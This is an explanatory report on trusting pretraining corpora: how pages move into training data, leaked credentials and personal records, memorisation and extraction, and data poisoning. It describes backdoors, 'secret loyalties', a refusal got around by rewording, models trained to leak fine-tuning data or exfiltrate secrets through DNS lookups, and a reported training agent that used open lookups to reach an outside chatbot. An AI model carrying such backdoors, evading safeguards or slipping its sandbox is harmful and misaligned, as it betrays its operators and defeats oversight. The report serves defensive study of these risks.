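# Trust in pretraining data: finding hidden material and rebuilding models from inspected inputs

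## What goes into a pretraining corpus, and whom does its builder have to trust?

A pretraining corpus is the text, code and images that a language model learns from before any later tuning. For a large model, it runs to trillions of words, much of it copied from the public web, and no one has read it in full. The developer assembles the corpus and trains the model on it, but usually releases only the model, so users have to trust a corpus they can't inspect.

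American intelligence agencies are in this position. In May 2024 Microsoft gave them a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, running on a cloud with an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world. Fortune (2024) reported, citing a Microsoft executive, that no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before. An air gap helps keep analysts' questions from leaking out, but it doesn't change what the model learned before it was installed. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) lists hidden biases among the risks of cloud-hosted models, and a bias in the model itself would still be there on the closed network. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes most of the commercial models that the agencies acquire as black boxes, because the agency gets the final model but no access to the training data, and gives GPT-4 as an example.

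The US military buys in much the same way, but from more suppliers. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has signed agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers after a dispute over what the military could use Anthropic's models for. Emil Michael, the official in charge, wanted several models in case one fell behind, and each supplier also brings its own corpus.

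The rules put little pressure on intelligence agencies to inspect the training data of models they buy. In its interim guidance on buying models, the Intelligence Community (2024) told its agencies to review the data "to the extent reasonable and practicable". Under the same guidance, buying a model does not generally count as "collecting" the personal information in its corpus, though this depends in particular on whether the agency can access that data in its original form. An agency that asked for the corpus in order to inspect it might therefore take on legal duties it would otherwise avoid. Congress had passed a law that requires documentation of the data used to train the agencies' models, according to The Washington Times (2024).

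Developers disclose little. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on transparency and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though changes to the criteria and the list of companies make the drop look somewhat larger than it was. Three influential developers who publish their models (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30, so downloading an "open" model does not solve the problem.

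An agency that finds this unacceptable has one drastic option, a clean rebuild. It draws a trust boundary between the systems and people it has checked and those it has not, then trains a model again inside that boundary using only inputs it has inspected. How much a rebuild would help depends on what goes into a corpus and who can alter it before training.

### Tokens, weights and a corpus to calculate with

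Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model reads a run of tokens and predicts the next one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The model memorises some passages closely enough that someone can make it reproduce them, although the weights do not contain the corpus the way a disk contains files.

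The calculations in later sections assume a reference corpus of 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens. Some real corpora are smaller and others are larger. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, and the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) on 20.7 trillion. Reflection, one of the War Department's eight suppliers, trained the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on 23.8 trillion.

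If a person needs three minutes to read a 1,000-token document, reading the reference corpus once would take 500 million hours. That is a year of work for 250,000 people, so inspecting the whole corpus requires software.

### One page on its way into the weights

A pretraining corpus might include a small manufacturer's web page on how to reset one of its pumps. The site's owner can rewrite the page at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the site or later takes over its address. If the page accepts comments, readers can add to it too.

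A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Its pre-2023 pages alone come to 240 trillion tokens in the version used for the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). The crawl's operator decides which pages to fetch and when. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a crawling service can change how it removes duplicates, or a data vendor how it cleans its files, without issuing a new version number. The change then enters the dataset unnoticed unless the builder recorded the state of the source on the day of collection.

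The next program removes menus and formatting and keeps what it identifies as the text, which may differ from what a visitor to the page sees. If the manufacturer published its instructions as a PDF, the extractor may itself be an AI model, such as the one the A.X K2 team used to read images of Korean pages. The builder then has to trust the model to transcribe correctly, because nothing in the extracted text would mark a wrong digit in a pressure setting as an error.

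Then comes deduplication. The JoyAI team used a common method called MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping runs, in their case of seven units. A hash function turns every run into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. For two documents with sets of runs $A$ and $B$, the chance that their smallest numbers agree is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the share of runs that they have in common. Repeating this with many hash functions lets the program find near-copies among billions of documents without comparing every pair. Someone still has to choose how similar is too similar, and which copy survives. If another site carries the pump instructions with one step altered, that choice decides which version the model learns.

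Quality filtering removes far more. *OPEN-1B* (2026) kept only about a quarter of one large web collection, based on a classifier's score for educational value. The JoyAI team blocked known malicious domains, kept text that a small classifier confidently recognised as English or Chinese, screened for prohibited content, and scored what remained with two filters it had built from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Anyone who builds a filter this way also depends on Alibaba's weights. A filter's author can let a page through or drop it, and a missing page is very hard to notice.

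Developers adopted these filters mainly to get better models for less computing, but that reason may weaken. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models with at least 330 million weights, once trained long enough, did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on the output of any of five filters. The pools held at most 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of the reference corpus, so the result may not hold at full scale. If it does, developers would have a commercial reason to drop the filters, even though they also catch some hostile text.

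A developer may also have another model write exercises or explanations from the page. Training data that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data. Both the A.X K2 and the JoyAI corpora include it, and the A.X K2 team generated some of its new material with other developers' open models. Anything those models learned from their own corpora, which the builder may never have seen, can enter the new corpus through the text they generate.

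Next the developer sets the mixture, the share of training that each source supplies. Suppose the pump page sits in a collection of one million documents, or 1 billion tokens, which is 0.01 percent of the reference corpus. At that share the model reads the page once. If someone raises the collection's share to 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token run, the model reads it about 100 times:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{13}}{10^{9}} = 100$$

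Someone could change a corpus's mixture, the proportions in which its sources are combined, without altering any document. Every file would still match its entry in a manifest, a list of the files with a cryptographic fingerprint of each. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends recording the mixture cryptographically as well.

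Finally, the training program joins the documents end to end and cuts the stream into windows, which are 4,096 tokens long in OPEN-1B. The pump page may share its window with a recipe and half a court ruling. Any engineer who can write to the storage can still change the text at this stage, and so can a compromised software package, as the Coalition for Secure AI warns. Cesarano and Monperrus traced a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulls in 11,508 software packages.

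Many builders do not carry out all of these steps themselves. *OPEN-1B* is subtitled "A Fully Auditable Training Run", but its team relied on the filtering and deduplication already done on the datasets it downloaded and did no further deduplication. Two of those datasets overlap, so the pump page could be in the corpus twice. The *EngGPT2* (2026) team, which presents its model as "sovereign", likewise left cleaning and the removal of personal data to the original dataset creators, but added its own copyright filter. An auditor can check which files these teams used, but other people made the decisions that shaped those files and ran the hosting services from which the teams downloaded them.

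### Secrets that get in, and text that changes the model

Two things can go wrong along this route. The first is a failure of confidentiality, which can happen without an attacker. If the manufacturer's engineer accidentally leaves a customer's password on the page, the corpus will contain it, and a model that memorises the password can reveal it.

Someone might edit the page to make a model trained on it behave differently. This is data poisoning, a failure of integrity. The edited text may contain no secret and may look ordinary. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate attacks that only make a model worse from attacks that make it serve the attacker. The second group includes a general political slant, which they think evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. It also includes the backdoor, behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears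 in its input, such as writing insecure code when it recognises a government project. The most serious case, in their view, is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, with no trigger needed. They judged that models at the time could not scheme in this way but might soon be able to.

A defence against one failure often does nothing about the other. Feldman argues that memorisation is becoming easier to manage, partly because developers can filter personal details out of a model's answers. Such a filter would not catch flawed code produced by a backdoor. The intelligence agencies' interim guidance also mostly covers the confidentiality of Americans' personal information.

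Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where it is supposed to stay, and "hidden exfiltration" can refer to two different attacks. An insider could slip secret files into a corpus, wait for the company to release the model, and then prompt it from outside to reveal them. Or an attacker could poison the corpus so that the finished model, when used inside an agency with access to its documents, sends them out. A search of the corpus for secrets would not detect the second attack, because the stolen documents need never have been in the corpus.

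### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, because they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotage. They rate employees as moderately likely attackers and single out executives, who can often override security controls. They expect terrorist groups to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public datasets. They also list AI systems with goals of their own, which might tamper with the training of a successor. A model that writes synthetic data for the next model already has the access to do this. They leave out criminals, who they think would profit little from corrupting a model. That reasoning applies only to attacks on integrity, since criminals can profit from stealing passwords and personal records.

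An attacker's position matters as much as their motive. An insider can read the filters before writing the text, but an outsider who puts text on the web can't tell whether it will get through. The outsider's chances are still better than this suggests, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

### Why code review does not carry over

Software companies have long had to trust code they did not write, and they have tools for doing so. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google extends these tools to AI with signed records of how a file was made and from what, and with data lineage, which records where each piece of data came from and what happened to it before training. Cesarano and Monperrus reply that the mechanisms do not transfer. The two positions are closer than they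 look, because a signature can show that a file of weights is the one the developer released, but not what the weights will do. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a matching fingerprint does not prove that the stated training procedure produced the weights.

The difficulty lies in how training works. At each step $t$ the program takes a batch of text $B_t$ and changes the weights $\theta$ according to

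$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t, B_t),$$

where $L$ measures the error of the model's predictions, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The change that the pump page causes depends on $\theta_t$, and so on everything the model has read before it, as well as on whatever else is in the batch. Every later step then builds on the result. With 4 million tokens to a batch, the reference corpus makes 2.5 million steps. The same page read early or late leaves a different trace, and no one can work out either trace from the page alone.

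Source code can be unsafe even when people can read it. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the 2021 flaw in Log4j, widely used software that sat up to twelve layers deep in other programs. But once engineers had found the flaw, they could identify the code responsible, explain what it did and replace it. Someone who finds a poisoned document in a corpus still does not know how it affected the model, and deleting it doesn't change the model's weights. Feldman notes that the only reliable way to remove a single document's influence from a model is to retrain the model in full.

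## How does sensitive data get into a corpus, and how can a model give it away?

Many secrets reach a corpus because someone published them by mistake and a crawler saved the page. Credentials, the passwords and access keys that let a person or program log in to a service, are the easiest kind to count because researchers can check whether they still work. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports a count from the December 2024 Common Crawl archive, which holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, ran its scanner, TruffleHog, over the archive and counted only credentials that the issuing service accepted.

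The scan found 11,908 working credentials. About 63 percent of them appeared on more than one page, and one key for Walk Score, a service that rates neighbourhoods, appeared 57,029 times. Truffle scanned the public archive, not the corpus DeepSeek made from it, despite the report's title. About one page in a thousand, or 2.76 million pages, contained a working credential. At that rate the reference corpus would include some 10 million such documents. The true figure would probably be much lower, because many of these keys sit in scripts and web forms, which text extraction usually removes.

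Code collections lose less because the code is the text. GitGuardian, which sells detection software, counted 23.8 million secrets in the changes that programmers published during 2024 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It found at least one secret in 4.61 percent of the public projects it scanned, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026).

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched records of about 10 million websites as a browser loads them, including scripts. They found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, which had been exposed for 12 months on average. They object that Truffle's count includes keys that are safe to publish, and that the archive misses most of what loads after the first response. The second point is mildly reassuring for corpus builders, because a crawler that doesn't run a page's scripts won't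 collect the keys those scripts fetch.

The other scan shows that a harmless string can become a secret after a crawler has saved it. For years Google told developers to paste their keys for services such as Maps into web pages. Later, if someone switched on Google's Gemini models in the same project, the old key could also open private files stored there. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, reported 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 Common Crawl. Anyone who cleaned those pages before Gemini existed would have had no reason to remove the keys.

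### Personal documents, reposted files and conversations

Personal data is harder to count, because no service will confirm that a passport is genuine. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. They downloaded a random 0.1 percent, used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal details, then checked flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and US Social Security numbers.

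The auditors estimated how many résumés of real people the full collection contains. A keyword search of a sample returned 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé that was not an obvious fake. For 168 of those, they found a matching person online. Scaling that number up by a thousand and allowing for sampling error gives between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the full collection, and the search will have missed some. Several résumés disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The curators had warned that sensitive data was likely and had set their download program to blur faces, but the auditors estimate that the program leaves at least 100 million faces unblurred.

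CommonPool is a collection for image models, and text-only training would leave out a photographed passport. A developer who trains on images would include it, and one who extracts text from scanned documents might too. Ordinary text also contains plenty of personal data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, an older public corpus of 383 billion tokens, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. At the same density, the reference corpus would contain about 330 million.

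People often did not choose to publish the sensitive material about them, or can no longer withdraw it. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number, on a military document, to a social media account in the holder's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. For many other identity documents, they could not tell whether the owner or a thief had uploaded them. They also describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image collection, and asked to have them removed. One of the collection's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

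Classified material can spill into an unclassified collection in the same way, even when no one intends to train on it. Under American rules, a leaked document stays classified, so a builder that crawls a site reposting leaked files may end up holding classified text without any breach of its own systems. No public audit appears to have counted such documents in a training corpus.

Users also share secrets with chatbots, and these can enter a corpus if a developer trains on the conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 distinct keys that users had pasted into a collection of coding conversations, some of which still worked. Coding agents can see far more than a user would paste because they work directly on the user's files. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one user's allegation that a coding tool called ZCode uploaded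 entire project histories without clear consent. Such histories can contain passwords that the programmer deleted long ago. The allegation is unproven, and it concerns the upload rather than any later training.

AI agents also publish text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings that looked like access keys in posts on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents. Nobody checked whether the strings were working keys, but a crawler would save them like any other text.

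Bought or licensed data is the hardest to assess. Truffle scanned Common Crawl because it had no access to proprietary datasets, and no comparable public scan of vendors' data seems to exist. A buyer would have to scan the files itself or accept the vendor's account of them.

### How secret scanning works, and what it misses

A scanner such as TruffleHog starts by searching for patterns. According to Semgrep's *Conceptual overview*, it looks for a prefix that a service puts on its keys, then checks that the rest has the expected length and format. The share of matches that are working keys varies widely by service. In the scan by Demir and colleagues, 85 percent of the strings that looked like keys for the messaging service Telegram worked, because the format is so distinctive. The pattern for GitHub keys was just 40 characters from a small alphabet, and it matched 1.9 million strings. Most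 were tracking numbers or file fingerprints, and only 119 were working keys.

Many scanners also test how random a string is, since software generates most keys at random. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the string's characters that are the character $c$. Eight identical characters score 0 bits, and eight different ones score 3. The test helps to discard placeholders such as a row of x's, but it can't separate a key from a file fingerprint, which looks just as random. It also does little to pick out a password that someone made from a word and a year.

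Where it can, the scanner then checks whether the issuing service accepts the candidate, using a request that changes nothing. Leon explains in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that scanners without this step produced far too many false alarms for security teams to handle. The replies still need interpreting, because some services send an error code for a valid key whose owner has used up an allowance, and others report success for nearly every request.

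A live check is less useful for cleaning a corpus than for warning the owners of leaked keys. It can't test the password to a company's internal database, and a builder on an air-gapped network can't contact the services. False alarms also matter less in cleaning. Of the roughly 2 million candidates that Demir and colleagues found, only 0.09 percent passed the live check, but a builder could mask all 2 million and lose little except some tracking numbers.

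The larger problem is secrets that scanners miss. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from one organisation's web applications. The best scanner that only read the files found 36.6 percent of the credentials. The best one designed to scan running applications found 77.8 percent, and all nine missed 27. The language model that Gorijala used to help compile the list also missed those 27, which only a human analyst found. The percentages may not apply to other data, because the organisation relies mostly on Microsoft's cloud and was the only one sampled. Gorijala also discloses a conflict of interest as a tool developer.

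Scanners miss some secrets because they are encoded. TruffleHog can undo common encodings, but Gorijala found credentials that the application's developers had encrypted and stored next to the decryption key. Every scanner that only read the files missed them, though anyone who ran the program could recover them. Scanners have the same difficulty with a secret that a program assembles from fragments.

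Secrets written in ordinary prose have no fixed format for a pattern to match. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors do not cover credentials written into the plain-language instructions that people give to agents. If the pump manufacturer's page tells engineers that the gate code is the year the factory opened, no pattern will find it. Most classified facts also lack a distinctive format. For example, a sentence that gives the date of an operation looks like any other sentence with a date.

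Some facts are sensitive only in combination. In one of Gorijala's cases, a web page's code contained four values, including an application's public name, its password, and the address of the service it used. The name and address were harmless alone, and even the password was of limited use without the other values. With all four, Gorijala could log in as the application and retrieve users' profiles. Those values were all in the same file, but sensitive combinations can also be spread across documents. A supplier's delivery schedule and a crew's leave dates might together reveal when a ship will sail, and they could be in documents separated by a billion others. A scanner that examines one document at a time cannot connect them.

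### Why repetition matters

A secret that gets past the scanners does harm through the model only if the model memorises it and someone can extract it, meaning get the model to output it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for extraction. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

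A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a secret consists of the tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ and follows some context $c$, the chance that the model produces all of it is

$$P(s \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

Each time the passage appears in training, the weight update tends to raise these probabilities. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that checking only the model's most likely answer can miss a secret that repeated attempts would recover. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent.

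The best evidence on repetition comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which inserted biographies, book passages and other texts into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text between 0 and 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is easier to extract from a model trained on a small corpus than from one trained on a large corpus. Models also tended to forget material that appeared only early in training.

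By that measure, the pump page's 100 readings when someone changed the mixture are less alarming than they sound, because in 10 trillion tokens they are as frequent as a single reading in the smaller Hubble corpus. A key that appears on tens of thousands of pages is a greater risk. The rule may not hold exactly at this scale, since Hubble's largest corpus was a twentieth the size of the reference corpus and its largest model had only 8 billion weights. Larger models memorise more, so a developer who enlarges both the corpus and the model may gain little protection.

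Deduplication removes repeated passages and near-copies from training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. Other early results were weaker. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that deduplicating the Pile reduced memorisation only slightly, perhaps because the models were trained on one and a half passes through the smaller corpus. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that deduplication left the most strongly memorised examples mostly unaffected, though it removed only about 3 percent of the data in that test.

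Near-copies explain part of the shortfall. A near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, according to a summary in *Merlin* (2026). They are also common. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in the Pile, a tenth of the sequences that appeared 32 times also had more than 32 near-copies.

Deduplicating whole documents also doesn't remove a short secret that appears in many different ones. The Walk Score key was on 1,871 subdomains, and if those pages differ enough, deduplication will keep them all. A builder can count key-like strings across the corpus and mask the ones that repeat.

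### What people have extracted

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini showed that an outsider can recover training text from a language model, using OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2023, another team got ChatGPT to reproduce training data despite its safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the team found a wording that got around its safeguards, then reproduced 95.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after the first chapter.

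These are the extremes, and for most of the other books they tried, the team recovered 10 percent or less. A famous novel also appears in web text many times, both whole and in quotation, so we can infer little from these results about a password that appears once. The results do show that a refusal is weak protection for something a model has memorised.

Subramani and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of research models trained on the Pile, would reproduce personal data from that corpus. They took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the corpus and prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each one. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent.

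Some of these successes may be guesses. If the prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model can often work out the email address without having memorised it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that Luo and colleagues argue such cues inflate estimates of memorisation. Pythia's results partly fit that argument. The largest model reproduced nearly 20 percent of email addresses but only 3 percent of ordinary phone numbers, which can't be worked out from a name. But it also reproduced 14 percent of internet addresses, which are hard to guess from a name. To separate memorisation from guessing, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) also uses prompts without cues, such as a plain request for a list of email addresses.

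Access keys avoid this ambiguity, because no one guesses a long random string by luck. Zhao and colleagues extracted keys from three deployed models, which they list as Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by having the models complete ordinary code. They needed only the models' written answers, not their weights or probabilities. They show six keys and found all of them on public GitHub pages.

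That match is good evidence that the keys came from training data, but it is only weak evidence of new harm because anyone could have found them by searching GitHub. For ethical reasons, the team did not test whether the keys still worked, and some may be examples that programmers copy from one another. A working key that its owner has deleted from the web and that remains only in a model would be more worrying, but the experiment doesn't show one.

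A model may also reveal things that no document states. In early tests for Hubble, even small models trained on chat histories revealed personal traits that were only implicit in the speakers' messages. Removing names and numbers from a corpus would not prevent that.

### Models built to leak

In all these cases the model leaks by accident, but someone who controls a model before its user gets it can also prepare it to leak. Many organisations download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own, often private, data. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that a corrupted pretrained model can capture some of that data, but their method needed a kind of access to the model's inputs and internal numbers that users of a deployed chatbot don't have.

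Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, removed that requirement. Before releasing a model, they trained it to repeat questions from its training data when given a particular instruction. After a second developer fine-tuned the model, the same instruction made it repeat that developer's questions instead. In a realistic setting, they recovered up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 private questions word for word, and 94.9 percent when they knew how the questions began. For one model with 8 billion weights, this preparation raised the average overlap score between the best of ten attempts and a real question from about 30 percent to over 80 percent.

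The attacker has to supply the original model and later be able to query the fine-tuned one. An outside supplier could not query a model running on a closed network, though an insider might. The attack also relies on a default setting in several popular fine-tuning programs, which train the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, so training on the answers alone should undermine it. Zhang and colleagues tried probing the model for suspicious recall, fine-tuning it for longer, and adding noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, but none of these defences stopped the attack without making the model substantially worse.

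In the second kind of attack, the model itself sends the data out. Haryati and Zychlinski fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 8 billion weights to do this in about three hours on one Apple computer (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, October 2026). When the model runs as an agent that can execute commands, it reads a secret from its working environment at the start of a conversation and sends it out hidden in name lookups (the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical address). It then answers the user normally. In a chat without tools it does nothing unusual, so testing it only by chatting would not reveal the attack. Instructions forbidding the behaviour failed in all 20 trials.

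Haryati and Zychlinski's attack doesn't require access to the victim's network. It works only if the victim downloads their weights, the agent software runs the model's first command without asking for approval, the model can access the secret, and name lookups eventually reach the public internet. Many restricted environments allow these lookups while blocking all other traffic. An operator can prevent the attack by allowing lookups only for approved names, and can detect attempts by logging lookups and planting fake secrets. A true air gap would also prevent the attack, because lookups couldn't reach the public internet.

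A model may find this opening even if nobody has tampered with it. Haryati and Zychlinski recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which a research agent in training discovered that lookups still reached the outside world and used them to consult another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its most capable models' training with tools while it fixed the problem.

Zhang's team trained the weights themselves, with full control over the examples, and so did Haryati and Zychlinski. Neither experiment shows that someone who could only plant text among the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus would get the same result.

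## How does malicious material get in, and how little of it is enough?

An attacker who can plant text but can't touch the weights has to get that text into the corpus, and in large enough amounts to change the model. Researchers long concentrated on the second requirement. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a large literature had assumed the attacker could alter the training data. They asked whether anyone actually could, and found two ways to do it, both of which depend on timing.

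### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. The maintainers of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, publish the images' addresses, and anyone who wants the images downloads them from the original sites. If a site has changed since the list was made, the downloader gets something the maintainers never saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

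The attacker can control what a site serves by buying its domain name, which anyone can do once the owner stops paying and the name lapses. The team checked ten image collections in 2022 and found lapsed domains for sale in all of them. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar collection. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, 0.1 percent of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

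To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the team bought six domains from each, logged the requests, and answered them all with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the collection, made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

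Maintainers have partly closed this route. Six of the collections now include a hash of each image, and the most popular download program has an option to check it. The drawback is that the check also rejects harmless changes, such as a site resizing its pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three collections that appeared after the team first released its paper had no hashes.

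Builders of text corpora are less exposed, because Common Crawl stores the pages. Once it has saved the pump manufacturer's page, buying the manufacturer's old address doesn't change that copy. But someone who buys the address before the next crawl can put anything there, and a hash taken then would match the poisoned page.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Corpus builders use the official snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. In 2022 the snapshot program copied English articles twice a month in a fixed order. If an attacker changes an article just before the program reaches it, the change stays in the snapshot even if volunteers undo it on the live site within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

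They could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach an article. They put the total uncertainty at about an hour, and about 32 percent of corrections took longer than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could have got edits into a snapshot for 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent.

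These are estimates, because the team made no edits. The team expects that Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these figures, but an attacker would need far less than 6.5 percent.

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers catch vandalism in 2.5 hours on average, and the attacker doesn't keep restoring it, about 90 percent of articles would then be safe from a single edit. The team also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. They reported the problem to Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged it, but the paper doesn't record any change to the snapshots. A builder can act without waiting for a change, because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, which makes it possible to take an older snapshot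 and apply the corrections volunteers made in the days after it.

Both routes require the attacker to own a page or to act within a narrow time window. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined an easier route: comment sections and similar public discussion features on other people's websites. They also developed a way to estimate how much planted text remains after crawling and curation, which earlier work had mostly ignored. They conclude that planted text could enter a corpus through comments.

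### From a share of the corpus to a number of documents

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poisoning only the pretraining data could affect a finished chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model from a text predictor into an assistant, first with examples of good answers and then with pairs of better and worse ones.

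The team tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or get a fact wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California. All except the backdoor for harmful requests measurably survived post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100 percent of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones. This attack also survived when the team cut the poison to 0.001 percent of the pretraining data.

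If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus, large models have some protection. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the reference corpus would take 10 million documents, and even 0.001 percent would take 100,000. But every model in this experiment read the same 100 billion tokens, so the results could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They put 100, 250 or 500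 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The intended behaviour was again gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

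$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

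With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

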